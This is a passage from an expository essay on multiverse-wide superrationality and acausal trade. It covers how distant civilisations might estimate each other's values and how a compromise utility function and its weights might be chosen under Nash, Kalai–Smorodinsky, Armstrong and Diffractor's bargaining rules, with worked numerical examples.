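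A value may also be common here but refer to something that exists only here. Extraterrestrials will generally care less than humans about the United States or the Bible. A useful test is to remove the proper names from a value and see whether anything remains that an alien could want. Loyalty to one's own country may not pass this test, though a wish to preserve local traditions in general does. Some local causes also have many opponents, so they may not get positive weight in a compromise.

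Oesterheld applies this idea to a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. He argues that loyalty, authority and sanctity usually attach to one's own group, while care and fairness apply more widely. Some people, however, want children everywhere to respect their parents, and progressives and libertarians disagree about what is fair. His conclusion may still be right, but it matches the politics of the communities where ideas like this have found most support, which is one of the signs of projection.

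### Whether the evidence is too thin

A commenter on *Request for input on multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR)* argues that if we can know what other civilisations value, their values are probably similar to ours, so there is little to trade. If we can't know, the commenter says, MSR is irrelevant. The commenter allows for some exceptions. For example, we might guess how values would differ in a species that has many offspring and invests little in each.

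The first half of the dilemma overlooks how much humans disagree. CLR advises concentrating on familiar values because it assumes that much of the multiverse resembles what we can study here. Even if it does, A and B could both be human movements with different values, and so have something to trade. The second half treats knowledge as all or nothing, but A might have a rough idea of what many parties want without knowing any of them well.

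People have also told Oesterheld in private that we should serve only our own values because we are so uncertain about those of others. He replies that we don't know how common our own values are either. The objection to serving others' values would be stronger on a planet where everyone agreed, but on Earth, whatever one's values are, other values are probably about as common. We can also help others in some ways without knowing their values, such as by leaving the question to successors who will know more.

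Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile poses a different problem. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but doesn't dislike boredom, so it replays one excellent experience forever. If leaving out one component can ruin the result, acting on a rough idea of what aliens want might barely help them. Oesterheld thinks this goes too far, because a monotonous but happy world is still much better than one full of suffering, though he admits that his own values may influence this judgement. He adds that A doesn't have to satisfy any particular species. A slightly misdirected attempt to help one group will help a similar group instead if agents' values lie close together, but it may help nobody if those values form small, widely separated clusters.

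Weak evidence about what distant agents value can be enough to act on when many of them may want the same kind of help. Suppose A and ten other parties each have a weight of 1 in the compromise, and A can't identify the others' goals. A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that all ten give half of their weight to kindness between the inhabitants of other regions. The expected weight of kindness is then $10 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. If resources achieve as much for kindness as for A's own goal, A should promote kindness, even though probably none of the ten cares about it. With only one other party, the expected weight would be 0.15.

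Oesterheld makes the general argument for favouring shared concerns but warns that values can't always simply be added together. Most people, for instance, may care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches a certain level. Others may care only about something peculiar to themselves, and they would lose if resources shifted towards shared concerns. A must also consider whether anyone would object to its help. If there were a 10 per cent chance that all ten parties disliked kindness as strongly as they might have liked it, the expected weight of kindness would fall to 1, and A would do just as well by serving its own goal.

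## Why all parties must maximise the same weighted sum

Once civilisation A has estimated what distant parties want, it still needs a rule for dividing its resources between their goals and its own. Oesterheld proposes that every party maximise one compromise utility function, a weighted sum of all their utilities. The parties could instead agree to always help whichever goal is doing worst, or each could choose its own weights.

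We can test these alternatives on Alice and Bob, from Treutlein's example. If Alice's region puts $x$ of its 10 units into Bob's goal and Bob's region puts in $y$ of its 5, their utilities are

$$u_A = (10-x)+(5-y), \qquad u_B=\sqrt{2x}+\sqrt{2y}.$$

If each would otherwise serve only their own goal, then without trade Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16.

### Why add utilities at all

John Harsanyi published the main argument for adding utilities in 1955. The version that Oesterheld and Treutlein use assumes that if every party likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise must not rank it lower. Prospects can be lotteries, and both the parties and the compromise rank them by expected utility. It follows that the compromise is equivalent to

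$$u^* = \lambda_1u_1+\lambda_2u_2+\dots+\lambda_nu_n, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

If two prospects give Alice the same expected utility, and also give Bob the same expected utility, the compromise can't rank either prospect lower, so it must rank them equally. The value it gives a prospect therefore depends only on Alice's and Bob's expected utilities. A coin toss between an outcome that gives them 10 and 4 and one that gives them 12 and 2 has expected utilities of 11 and 3, so the compromise must value it exactly as much as getting 11 and 3 for certain. Because the compromise maximises expected utility, it must also value the coin toss halfway between the two outcomes. The same reasoning applies to any two outcomes and any odds, and only a weighted sum, plus perhaps a constant, meets both requirements in every case. If Bob's weight were negative, a gain for Bob alone would lower the total,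 which would violate the assumption.

Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but later authors found correct ones. His assumption that the compromise ranks lotteries by expected utility is a more serious worry, because it excludes the rule of helping whoever gains least. Suppose one outcome gives Alice a gain of 2 and Bob nothing, and another gives Bob 2 and Alice nothing. Under that rule each outcome is worth 0, yet a coin toss between them gives both an expected gain of 1. Someone who therefore thinks the coin toss is better than either outcome will reject Harsanyi's assumption.

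Some parties may have values that no single utility function can represent. For example, a suffering reducer might hold that no amount of art could make up for any amount of torture. Oesterheld suggests including only such a party's highest priority in the weighted sum, since under uncertainty the party will usually act on that priority alone.

The theorem allows weights of zero, so it doesn't require Alice to give Bob anything. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) considers a stricter requirement, that the compromise must rank an outcome higher if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This holds exactly when the weights can all be chosen to be positive. For example, Alice's region might contain a pigment that only Bob can use. If Bob's weight is zero, the compromise utility is the same whether the pigment is used or left in the ground. Treutlein notes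 in an online comment that maximising a sum with non-negative weights guarantees only that no alternative is better for everyone, whereas positive weights guarantee full Pareto optimality.

The weights aren't always unique. If two art lovers have identical utility functions, only the sum of their weights matters, so weights of 1 and 1 have the same effect as 2 and 0, or even 3 and −1.

### What different weights waste

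Harsanyi's theorem applies to each party's compromise separately, so it leaves open whether Alice and Bob should use the same one. Let Bob's utility have a weight of 1 in both regions, and let $w$ be the weight a region puts on Alice's. Alice's region chooses $x$ to maximise $w(10-x)+\sqrt{2x}$, which gives

$$x = \frac{1}{2w^2}.$$

Bob's region chooses $y$ in the same way.

| Weight on Alice's utility in her region | Weight on Alice's utility in Bob's region | Alice gets | Bob gets |
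|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 10.85 | 3.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 10.85 | 3.93 |
| 0.509 | 0.509 | 11.14 | 3.93 |

With a common weight, Alice gets 0.29 more and Bob loses nothing. Each region favours the other party's goal in the first row and its own in the second. The waste is the same in both cases, so being too generous is as inefficient as favouring oneself.

In the first row, Alice's region does so much for Bob's goal that giving him another unit of utility there would take about 2.5 units from Alice. In Bob's region it would take only about 1.4. Suppose Alice's region provides 0.1 less utility for Bob and his region makes up the difference. Alice gains 0.245 from the first change and loses 0.148 from the second, so she ends up almost 0.1 better off while Bob's total stays the same. They can keep making such swaps until Alice would lose the same amount per extra unit for Bob in both regions.

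Any common weight between about 0.45 and 0.63 makes both parties better off than without trade. Which weight they should choose within that range is a separate question.

### The proof

Treutlein proves that this holds for any number of regions, as long as each party's utility is the sum of what the regions contribute to it. If all regions maximise a sum with the same positive weights, the combined outcome is Pareto optimal. Because the weighted total is a sum of separate contributions from each region, maximising each contribution maximises the total. Any outcome that was better for one party and worse for nobody would have a higher total, so no such outcome can exist.

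He also proves that different weights waste something when each region's frontier is smooth. A region's frontier consists of the combinations of utilities it can produce where giving more to one party means giving less to another. The proof can be put in these steps:

1. Suppose the combined outcome is Pareto optimal. Then it maximises some weighted sum over everything the regions can jointly produce. *A fungibility theorem*, an online restatement of a result by Armstrong, derives this for any set of policies that agents can mix by lottery.
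2. Since contributions add up, each region's contribution must maximise that same sum within its own region. Otherwise, changing that one contribution would raise the total.
3. Each region's contribution also maximises the sum that the region actually uses.
4. At any point on a smooth frontier, the slope fixes the rate at which one party's utility trades off against another's. A weighted sum selects that point only if its weights match this rate, so the weights in steps 2 and 3 must be the same.
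5. This is true of every region, so all regions must be using the same weights.

Only the ratios between weights matter here. Weights of 1 and 2 are the same as weights of 5 and 10.

In 2017 Oesterheld was "moderately confident" that parties waste gains if they favour their own values, but had no formal proof. He argued that as long as the parties maximise different functions, they can keep trading until their functions converge. For example, two parties might each choose between producing 10 units for their own goal and 11 for the other's. If each counts the other's utility at 0.8 of its own, both choose their own goal and get 10 units, whereas equal weights would lead them to help each other and get 11.

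### Frontiers with corners

Favouring one's own goal does no harm if the parties never face a choice as close as 10 against 11. In Finnveden's example, the paperclip maximiser can make either one paperclip or six staples for \$6, while the staple maximiser can make one paperclip or one staple for the same amount. If a staple is worth between a sixth of a paperclip and a whole one, the best plan is for the paperclip maximiser to make only staples and the staple maximiser only paperclips. They would both follow this plan even if the paperclip maximiser valued a staple at 0.3 paperclips and the staple maximiser valued it at 0.8.

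This is possible because the outcome lies at a corner of the frontier, where many different sets of weights select the same point. Treutlein believes his result carries over "to some degree" to such cases, and says that using slightly different weights can still be Pareto optimal. In Finnveden's example, the weights can differ greatly. So the parties don't strictly have to use the same weights. But a party that doesn't know what choices others face can't tell how much the weights can differ without harm, and sharing the same weights avoids this problem.

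### Values that don't add up across regions

The proof depends on additive separability. If $a_j$ is what region $j$ does, party $i$'s utility must have the form

$$u_i(a_1,\dots,a_n)=u_{i,1}(a_1)+u_{i,2}(a_2)+\dots+u_{i,n}(a_n).$$

This assumption is natural when regions can't influence each other, but a party can still value what happens in one region differently depending on what happens in another.

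Suppose Bob's returns diminish with the total spent on his goal everywhere, so that his utility is $\sqrt{2(x+y)}$. He still gets 3.16 without trade, but a unit spent on his goal in Alice's region now helps him exactly as much as one spent in his own. Anything that helps one of them hurts the other, so they have nothing to gain from trade, and using different weights wastes nothing. Using the same weights doesn't help either. If Alice and Bob both set Alice's weight at 0.316, the weighted sum is highest when 5 units in total go to Bob's goal, but the weights don't determine which region should provide them. If each region provides all 5, Alice ends up with 5 instead of the 10 she would have had without any compromise.

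A party that cares about average welfare across the multiverse has a similar problem, because it can't judge whether to create people without knowing the welfare of people elsewhere. Suppose it can create 100 people with a welfare of 6. If the only other people are 100 with a welfare of 4, this raises the average from 4 to 5. If the others have a welfare of 8, it lowers the average from 8 to 7.

Agents in one region of a very large universe barely change average welfare on their own, so they might treat it as fixed and approve of creating anyone whose welfare is above it. This approximation is less reliable when their choices are linked to those of agents in many other regions, because together they could change the average substantially. It is therefore least reliable for the agents who have most reason to take part in acausal trade.

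Oesterheld gives the example of a party that wants at least one proof or disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, to exist somewhere, and places no value on further ones. If all regions give this goal the same weight and reason identically, they may all work on the problem or all leave it to someone else.

Randomising can help. Oesterheld adapts one of Hofstadter's puzzles, in which twenty similar players can't communicate and each may send in a reply. If exactly five reply, those five get a billion dollars each, and otherwise nobody gets anything. If every player replies with probability $p$, the chance of success is

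$$\binom{20}{5}p^5(1-p)^{15}.$$

The chance of success is highest when $p$ is one quarter, but even then it is only about 20 per cent. If the organiser has numbered the players from 1 to 20, and they all decide before looking at their own numbers that numbers 1 to 5 should reply, they are certain to succeed. Distant civilisations have no such numbering, so they may have to rely on chance.

Oesterheld suspects that most people who care about the multiverse have values that mostly add up across regions. They still can't ignore these problems, because the compromise also includes parties whose values don't add up this way.

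### Several acts for one compromise

Even when values are additive, a set of weights may not determine what each party should do. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players can each produce any pair of payoffs that sums to 1, including pairs in which one payoff is negative. Without a compromise, both get 0. The fair compromise gives each a total of 1. They can reach it either by both producing half a unit for each player, or by each producing 2 for itself and −1 for the other. But if player 1 produces 2 for itself and −1 for player 2, while player 2 splits evenly, the totals are 2.5 and −0.5, which leaves player 2 worse off than without trade.

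Treutlein shows that, with additive separability, the outcome of such a mismatch is still Pareto optimal, because every act in question maximises the same weighted sum. The mismatch can only distribute the gains differently from what the parties intended. This problem disappears if the set of achievable payoffs is strictly convex, meaning that its boundary has no straight stretches. For example, Alice and Bob can reach payoffs of 11 and 4 only if each region puts 2 units into Bob's goal.

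He also thinks the problem is unlikely to arise, because it requires two regions' frontiers to have straight stretches with exactly the same slope. A match is very unlikely if the frontiers are unrelated, but two civilisations with the same physics and similar technology could easily have matching ones. His other reply works better for such civilisations. They can look for a Schelling point, an option that people choose without communicating because it stands out. In the example above, this is probably the even split, which similar players in the same position have good reason to choose.

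### When fixed weights are not enough

The weights a rule corresponds to can change with the situation, as a commenter on *A fungibility theorem* points out. Suppose Alice and Bob follow Armstrong's rule that both sides should gain the same amount on their own scales. Each region then puts 2.05 units into Bob's goal, which corresponds to a weight of 0.49 on Alice's utility. If Bob had 8 units instead of 5, the weight would be 0.38. Both outcomes are Pareto optimal, but no single weighted sum selects both.

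Another participant replied that a single set of weights is enough if the parties choose a policy in advance and agree on how likely each situation is. Suppose Bob is equally likely to have 5 or 8 units. On average, a fixed weight of 0.43 gives him the same utility as the equal-gains rule and gives Alice 0.08 more, for the same reason that a common weight across regions avoids waste. But if Bob has only 5 units, Alice gets 9.6, which is less than she would have had without trade. As with an updateless compromise, she has to accept that possibility to get the higher average.

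The parties may find it difficult to agree on how likely each situation is. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that Harsanyi's theorem fails for an agent acting for several people who start with different beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob share one budget and will spend it after a coin toss. Alice is 90 per cent sure of heads and Bob is 90 per cent sure of tails. If all the money goes to Alice's goal on heads and to Bob's on tails, each expects to get 90 per cent of it, whereas an even split that ignores the coin gives each only half. Both therefore prefer weights that depend on how the coin lands. Treutlein's fuller model, which allows for uncertainty about the other parties, assumes a common prior, and he is unsure how far ECL breaks down without one.

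Stronger links to agents with the same goal can also justify giving that goal more weight in the compromise. Suppose there are 1,000 other suffering reducers in A's position and 1,000 art lovers in B's, each with 100 units. A's choice of compromise has a link of 0.2 to each of the suffering reducers and 0.1 to each of the art lovers. Leaving aside its own region, A should expect its goal to gain 121 if it adopts equal weights, and 236 if it gives its own goal twice the weight of the other and so keeps 80 of its 100 units for it. An art lover whose links mirror A's should likewise expect art to gain more if it gives art twice the weight.

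Equal weights would still be better for everyone if everyone adopted them. Treutlein's proof identifies the best outcomes the parties could jointly reach, but a party with weak links to the others can't expect them all to make the same choice it does. If every link in this example were perfect, A's goal would gain about 4,140 from the other regions under equal weights, compared with 3,420 under the biased weights.

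## Setting the weights

With the weight on Bob's utility fixed at 1, Alice and Bob both gain from trade if their regions put the same weight on Alice's utility and that weight is between about 0.45 and 0.63. Each needs a rule that selects one weight, and some reason to think the other uses the same rule.

The effect of giving everyone a weight of 1 depends on the units of each utility function, which are arbitrary. If Bob starts to measure his utility in units a hundredth of the size, his numbers become a hundred times larger, and maximizing the plain sum then puts all 15 units of resources toward his goal. Oesterheld observes that anyone who drops the weights still has to choose a scale for each utility function, which is the same problem as choosing weights. Harsanyi recommended a weight of 1 for everyone in questions of social welfare, and people who didn't know which position they would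 occupy might well choose it.

The parties could use a formula to scale each utility function, then add the scaled functions together. Or they could choose an outcome directly and then work out which weights lead to it.

### Rescaling utilities before adding them

The simplest formula, range normalisation, sets each party's worst possible outcome to 0 and its best to 1. It works well for Alice and Bob. Her utility can range from 0 to 15 and his from 0 to 7.63, so her weight is 7.63/15, or 0.51. Alice then gets 11.14 instead of the 10 she would get without trade, and Bob gets 3.93 instead of 3.16.

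Oesterheld objects that range normalisation can make a party worse off than no compromise. His example is a bargain between a millionaire and a beggar. Suppose A has 1,000 units of resources and B has 10, with the square-root returns of the opening example. Their utility functions have the same range, so each goal gets half the resources in both regions. A's goal gains 24.6, but it would have gained 31.6 if A had ignored B.

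Range normalisation, which scales each party's utilities from 0 to 1, can favour some parties over others even when all have equal resources. One party might care mostly about a state of affairs that is almost never attainable, while another only divides outcomes into good and bad. The first party then usually has only a tiny fraction of its scale at stake in any decision, so the compromise nearly always serves the second. If a party adopts range normalisation because it expects to benefit, its choice is weak evidence of what parties that expect to lose will do.

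Variance normalisation divides each party's utility function by its standard deviation, so that every function has a variance of 1. The scaling therefore depends on how widely the utilities are spread over all possible outcomes, not only on the two extremes. This helps a party that values only a few outcomes highly. If 1 per cent of outcomes are worth 1 to it and the rest almost nothing, its standard deviation is about 0.1. A party that values half of all outcomes at 1 and the rest at almost nothing has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so its utility function gets only a fifth of the weight.

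In 2020 William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued for variance normalisation because it gives everyone equal influence. They imagined that each party submits a utility function as a vote on what the group should maximise. Under strong assumptions about how little anyone knows, each party is then equally likely to change which option ranks best. Oesterheld had already called earlier work by Cotton-Barratt and MacAskill a promising way to set the weights. Variance normalisation gives a sensible result in his cake machine example. Once the two agents learn that the machine makes vanilla, the method doubles the weight of the agent who likes vanilla less, and both agents gain.

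Treutlein replies that equal influence doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. In his counterexample, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to spare player 2 a loss of 3. Player 2 can't compensate player 1, because its only alternative to its usual act is worse for both of them.

| | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither changes its usual act | 0 | 0 |
| Only player 1 changes | −1 | 3 |
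| Only player 2 changes | −3 | −1 |
| Both change | −4 | 2 |

If all four outcomes are equally likely, both players' utilities have the same variance, so normalisation leaves their weights at 1 to 1. The sum of their utilities is highest when only player 1 changes its act, which gives player 1 −1 when it could have had 0.

The example is weaker than it looks because Player 1 can't get more than 0 in any of the four outcomes. No rule could give it a gain, and Treutlein's own model leaves out parties in that position. He needs a case in which everyone could gain and variance normalisation still makes someone lose.

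Alice and Bob are such a case. If every way of dividing each region's resources is equally likely, Alice's utility has a variance of 10.42 and Bob's has 1.67, so her weight is $\sqrt{1.67/10.42}$, or 0.4. Each region puts 3.125 units into Bob's goal. Bob gets 5, but Alice gets only 8.75, less than the 10 she would have had without trade.

This result depends on which outcomes one counts. If each region is equally likely to give everything to Alice's goal or everything to Bob's, with nothing in between, her weight is 0.49. She gets 10.83 and Bob 4.08, so both gain. Parties who use variance normalisation therefore have to agree on a probability for every possible outcome, including those nobody would choose, before they can agree on weights.

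Equal influence also matters more in a vote than in a trade, because voters have to live with the result, while a distant civilisation can keep its resources. Treutlein therefore requires that every party expect to gain, including updateless parties, whose expected gain is judged by the beliefs they start from. He suspects, but hasn't proved, that any method that doesn't choose an outcome directly will sometimes violate this requirement.

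### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule in 1950 that selects an outcome. Let $d_i$ be what party $i$ gets if there is no compromise and $x_i$ what it gets from the bargain. Among outcomes in which nobody loses, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises the product of the gains:

$$(x_1-d_1)(x_2-d_2)\cdots(x_n-d_n).$$

For Alice and Bob, if each region puts $t$ units into Bob's goal, the product is

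$$(5-2t)\,(2\sqrt{2t}-\sqrt{10}).$$

The Nash product is highest at $t = 1.85$, where Alice gets 11.31 and Bob 3.84. At that point, raising Bob's utility by another unit would lower Alice's by 1.92 units in either region. The weight on her utility is therefore 1/1.92, or 0.52, and each region can reach the Nash solution by maximising Bob's utility plus 0.52 times Alice's.

Each party's weight is also inversely proportional to its gain, so all the weighted gains are equal. Alice gains 1.31 with a weight of 0.52, and Bob gains 0.68 with a weight of 1, so both weighted gains are 0.68. Oesterheld wanted a compromise that gives everyone the same expected gain, but he saw that "the same" has no meaning until someone chooses the units. The Nash solution determines those units, and it is the only outcome for which a single choice of units both equalizes everyone's gains and maximizes their total.

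The Nash solution also takes account of what each party could have achieved alone. When A has 1,000 units of resources and B has 10, it puts about 92 per cent of each region's resources into A's goal. A gets a utility of 33.4, compared with 31.6 alone, and B gets 9.6, compared with 3.2 alone.

Treutlein lists four conditions that a bargaining solution should plausibly meet:

- Nobody ends up worse off than without a compromise.
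- The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- A change in the units or zero point of a party's utility function makes no difference.
- If the parties swap names, their payoffs swap too.

Many rules meet all four conditions, but only the Nash solution also meets a fifth, independence of irrelevant alternatives. This requires that the parties still choose the same outcome if some of the others become unavailable. Terje Lensberg showed in 1988 that replacing this fifth condition with another, multilateral stability, also leaves only the Nash solution. Suppose a hundred parties have agreed on an outcome. If ninety-eight of them keep their payoffs and the other two bargain again over what remains, multilateral stability requires those two to get the same payoffs as before. Treutlein finds this condition very appealing.

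He has doubts about the one on names. It doesn't account for who contributes what, so it can treat two parties alike even when one produces nearly everything the bargain offers.

Economists have also reached the Nash solution by modelling bargaining. In the best-known model, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the parties take turns making offers. Suppose Alice and Bob could talk, and each refusal carried a 10 per cent chance of ending the talks. Each would then offer the other 90 per cent of the gain the other would have proposed for themselves, which is just enough to make refusal pointless. If Alice made the first offer, they would settle on 11.38 for her and 3.81 for him. If Bob did, they would settle on 11.24 for her and 3.88 for him. The product of the gains is the same in both deals. As the chance of the talks ending falls towards zero, both deals converge on the Nash solution.

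Agents in separate regions can't make offers, so the haggling model is at best indirect support for the Nash solution. It does show that the solution isn't just a product of one set of axioms. Treutlein hopes that bargaining without contact would have similar results, and is somewhat encouraged by work on programs that condition their behaviour on one another.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

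Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the main rival in 1975. Their solution compares each party's gain with the largest gain it could hope for. If $U_i$ is party $i$'s ideal payoff, the solution is the Pareto optimal outcome at which the fraction

$$\frac{x_i-d_i}{U_i-d_i}$$

is the same for everyone. If all 15 units in both regions went to Alice's goal she would have 15, and if they all went to Bob's he would have 7.63. Taking these as the ideals, each party gets 19 per cent of its ideal gain, which leaves Alice with 10.96 and Bob with 4.02.

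But many versions of the rule count only outcomes that leave the other party no worse off than without trade. Alice's ideal is then 12.5 and Bob's is 4.47. Each gets 52 per cent of the gain from no trade to its ideal, so Alice has 11.30 and Bob has 3.85, which is almost exactly the Nash solution.

The narrower definition fits the axioms better. One axiom that Treutlein gives for the many-party version requires each of $n$ parties to get at least $1/n$ of its ideal gain, which is half when there are two parties. If Alice's ideal is 15, half her ideal gain would take her to 12.5, which leaves Bob with no gain.

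Removing options can affect the two solutions differently. Suppose an obstacle rules out every deal that would give Alice more than 11.5. Her Nash payoff remains 11.31, because the Nash solution did not select any of those deals. Her Kalai–Smorodinsky payoff falls from 11.30 to 10.97, because it depends on the best payoff she could get, which is now lower.

People disagree about whether that is a defect. A negotiator who loses her most favourable options has lost something she could have offered to give up, so perhaps she should expect less. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) notes that critics have long attacked Nash's condition, and proves that a weaker version, with other standard axioms, allows a range of solutions connecting Nash's with Kalai and Smorodinsky's. These solutions still maximise a product of rescaled utilities, but how much each party counts in that product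 depends on the bargaining problem itself.

Treutlein prefers the Nash solution partly because of how the rival solution treats parties who share a goal. Suppose parties 1 and 2 share a goal and party 3 has a different one. Without a compromise, each party produces 1 unit for its own goal, so the payoffs are 2, 2 and 1. Cooperation produces 1 further unit to divide between the two goals. If the shared goal gets $s$ of it, the product of gains is $s \times s \times (1-s)$, which the Nash solution maximizes by setting $s$ to two thirds.

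| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Nash | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

(Treutlein prints 2.3 for party 3 under the Nash solution, which must be a slip, since only 1 unit is available to divide.)

He argues that if all three had different goals, each would have received a third of the extra unit, so two parties with the same goal should together receive two thirds. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the shared goal gets half of the extra unit however many parties hold it. Parties 1 and 2 each gain 0.5, which is more than the third they would have gained if their goals had differed, but Oesterheld warns that a party has little incentive to join a compromise if others with the same goal have already secured its share. Under the Nash solution, each additional party increases the goal's share.

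### Armstrong's proposal

In 2013 Armstrong proposed a rule meant to reflect how powerful each party is. He objected that the Nash solution ignores relative power and that there is no intrinsic reason to multiply utilities. He also thought that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution's emphasis on fairness generally lowers what parties can expect to gain. His post *Gains from trade* describes a bargain between a galaxy-spanning republic and a slug that may or may not own a leaf. If the two sides rescale their utilities in the abstract and add them, much of the galaxy's industry will go towards pleasing the slug.

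His remedy is to set each party's utility to 0 if there is no trade and to 1 if it could make all of the other's decisions as well as its own. All parties then maximise the sum of these utilities. Control of the slug would bring the republic at most one leaf, so a leaf counts as a whole unit for the republic. Control of the republic could bring the slug a galaxy, so a leaf is worth almost nothing on the slug's scale. The republic therefore gets nearly everything it wants.

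This is a form of rescaling, and like other forms, it can leave one party worse off than acting alone. With full control, Alice would gain 5 and Bob 4.47, so the weight on Alice's utility is 4.47/5, or 0.89. Alice then gets 13.75, while Bob gets 2.24, less than the 3.16 he could have had on his own.

Armstrong accepts that a party will sometimes lose. He argues that someone who doesn't know whom she will meet is as likely to be in the favoured position as in the other. On his scale, Alice gains 0.75 and Bob loses 0.21, an average gain of 0.27. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with the same ideals gives each of them 0.19. Restricting the rule to outcomes in which nobody loses would give Alice the whole gain, leave Bob with what he had, and lower the average to 0.25.

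But Bob knows which position he is in, and an agent who expects to lose has no reason to adopt the rule. The average also treats a unit of Alice's rescaled utility as equal to a unit of Bob's, and nobody has justified that comparison. Treutlein rejects the proposal because it doesn't guarantee that everyone gains. He adds that maximising a sum doesn't make the proposal special, since every Pareto optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum.

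Comments on the post point out that if two people both value resources linearly and one has slightly more, that person receives everything. Suppose Alice has 11 units and Carol has 10, and someone offers Alice 1 more and Carol 3 more. Alice should refuse the gift, because Carol would then be richer and would get everything. Armstrong confirmed this, and replied that any rule that maximises a sum will pick one end of a straight frontier. The Nash solution avoids such jumps. Treutlein notes that it changes only slightly after small changes in the available outcomes or in what the parties would get without a compromise. This is useful to parties who can only estimate both.

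### Diffractor's proposals

*Unifying Bargaining*, a 2022 series of posts by a writer who uses the name Diffractor, took up these questions too late for Treutlein to consider it in detail. It connects the Nash solution with rules for people who can pay one another. One of these rules, the cooperative-competitive value, splits a game into a part in which the players' interests coincide and a part in which they conflict. Suppose two hot-dog sellers can each work at a beach or an airport. The better seller would earn \$200 at the beach while the other earned \$50 at the airport. If they competed at the beach, she would earn \$100 and he would earn \$50. Under this rule, they should choose the first plan, which earns \$250 in total, and start with an equal split of \$125 each. She then gets \$25 more, half the difference between their earnings if they competed, and he gets \$25 less. So she works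 at the beach and pays him \$50.

Civilisations in separate regions can't pay each other and have no common unit like the dollar. In 1963 Harsanyi found a more general rule that doesn't require payments or a common unit, and Diffractor reached the same rule by different reasoning. It reduces to the Nash solution in ordinary bargaining and to the cooperative-competitive value when the players can make payments.

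The general rule has a serious flaw, because a player does better under it by acquiring nastier ways to harm the others. Diffractor therefore designed a replacement, the ROSE value (for random-order surplus extraction). The calculation assumes that the players act in a random order, and that those who act earlier can commit themselves and take as much of the joint gain as the later ones will tolerate. Each player receives the average of what it would get over all the possible orders. Players then gain nothing by threatening destruction that wouldn't itself benefit them. Diffractor doesn't claim that this is the final answer. Some conditional threats still work, and a bargaining problem can have several ROSE outcomes, so the parties could still disagree about which one to choose.

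### Whether distant parties would choose the same rule

Some solutions are easy to coordinate on merely because everyone knows the custom. For example, drivers in one country keep to the same side of the road because the law requires it. Oesterheld points out that distant civilisations share no customs, so a rule can stand out to all of them only because of features that each can discover for itself.

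Treutlein thinks agents in disconnected regions may each arrive at the Nash solution, because it is simple to state, follows from plausible axioms, and agrees with models of haggling. If we look for a simple, well-supported rule and find this one, others who reason as we do may well find it too. He describes this as a judgement of psychological plausibility, not a formal analysis.

Treutlein also reports that searches of the academic literature consistently found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution as on Kalai and Smorodinsky's. This is poor evidence about other planets. Nash's paper appeared twenty-five years earlier and his name is better known, and Treutlein admits that both may have influenced the count. He answers that a rule as simple as maximising a product would probably be found first in many places. That may be true, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, which gives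 everyone the same fraction of what they hoped for, is hardly more complicated, and we have only one history of economics to judge from.

The independent derivations of the Nash solution are better evidence that other civilisations would reach it than the number of papers about it. Nash's axioms, Lensberg's stability condition and Rubinstein's model of alternating offers start from different ideas and yield the same solution. But Lensberg and Rubinstein already knew Nash's result, and a civilisation without Nash's work might have explored other approaches.

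Parties may also choose the rule that suits them. Nalebuff (2019), writing about negotiation, observes that when two principles of fairness lead to different results, each side picks the one that favours it. He gives the conflict between Nash's axioms and those of Kalai and Smorodinsky as an example, and mentions that Eric van Damme derived the Nash solution in 1986 from a procedure for resolving such disputes. Experiments suggest that even people who can talk seldom agree on one outcome. Bono, in a paper on predicting the results of bargaining, reports that tests without a fixed procedure typically produce many different outcomes. However, the participants want money for themselves and aren't trying to identify a rule that strangers would also choose.

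The table shows how much is at stake for Alice and Bob.

| Rule | Weight on Alice's utility | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | | 10 | 3.16 |
| Variance, all divisions equally likely | 0.40 | 8.75 | 5.00 |
| Variance, all-or-nothing divisions | 0.49 | 10.83 | 4.08 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, ideals of 15 and 7.63 | 0.50 | 10.96 | 4.02 |
| Range | 0.51 | 11.14 | 3.93 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, ideals of 12.5 and 4.47 | 0.52 | 11.30 | 3.85 |
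| Nash | 0.52 | 11.31 | 3.84 |
| Armstrong | 0.89 | 13.75 | 2.24 |

Suppose Alice and Bob fail to coordinate, and each uses whichever of the two main solutions suits them better. Alice follows Nash, and Bob follows Kalai and Smorodinsky with the larger ideals. Alice gets 11.13 and Bob gets 3.93. If they had used a common weight that gave Bob the same amount, Alice would have had only 0.002 more. The loss is this small because the two weights are close together.

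A larger disagreement loses more of the gains from trade, but it needn't eliminate them. If Alice uses Armstrong's rule and Bob uses variance normalisation with all divisions equally likely, each has picked the rule in the table that favours them most. Alice still gets 11.25 and Bob 3.62, which is better for both than no trade, though a common weight could have given Alice another 0.48 without making Bob worse off. Alice does far worse if both adopt that form of variance normalisation. In this example, avoiding rules that take too much from one side matters more than finding exactly the same rule.

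This tolerance comes from Bob's diminishing returns, which make small changes in the weights cause only small changes in what each region does. In Oesterheld's example of three players dividing strawberry and vanilla cakes, each player values every further piece as much as the last. Maximizing a weighted sum therefore gives each flavour entirely to one player, and a slight change in the weights can move a whole flavour to someone else. With two flavours and three players, at least one player gets no cake unless the weights produce an exact tie, in which case several divisions are equally good under the compromise function. The players would have to agree directly on a division that benefits all three, because no set of weights selects one.

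## Fallback outcomes, threats and breakaway groups

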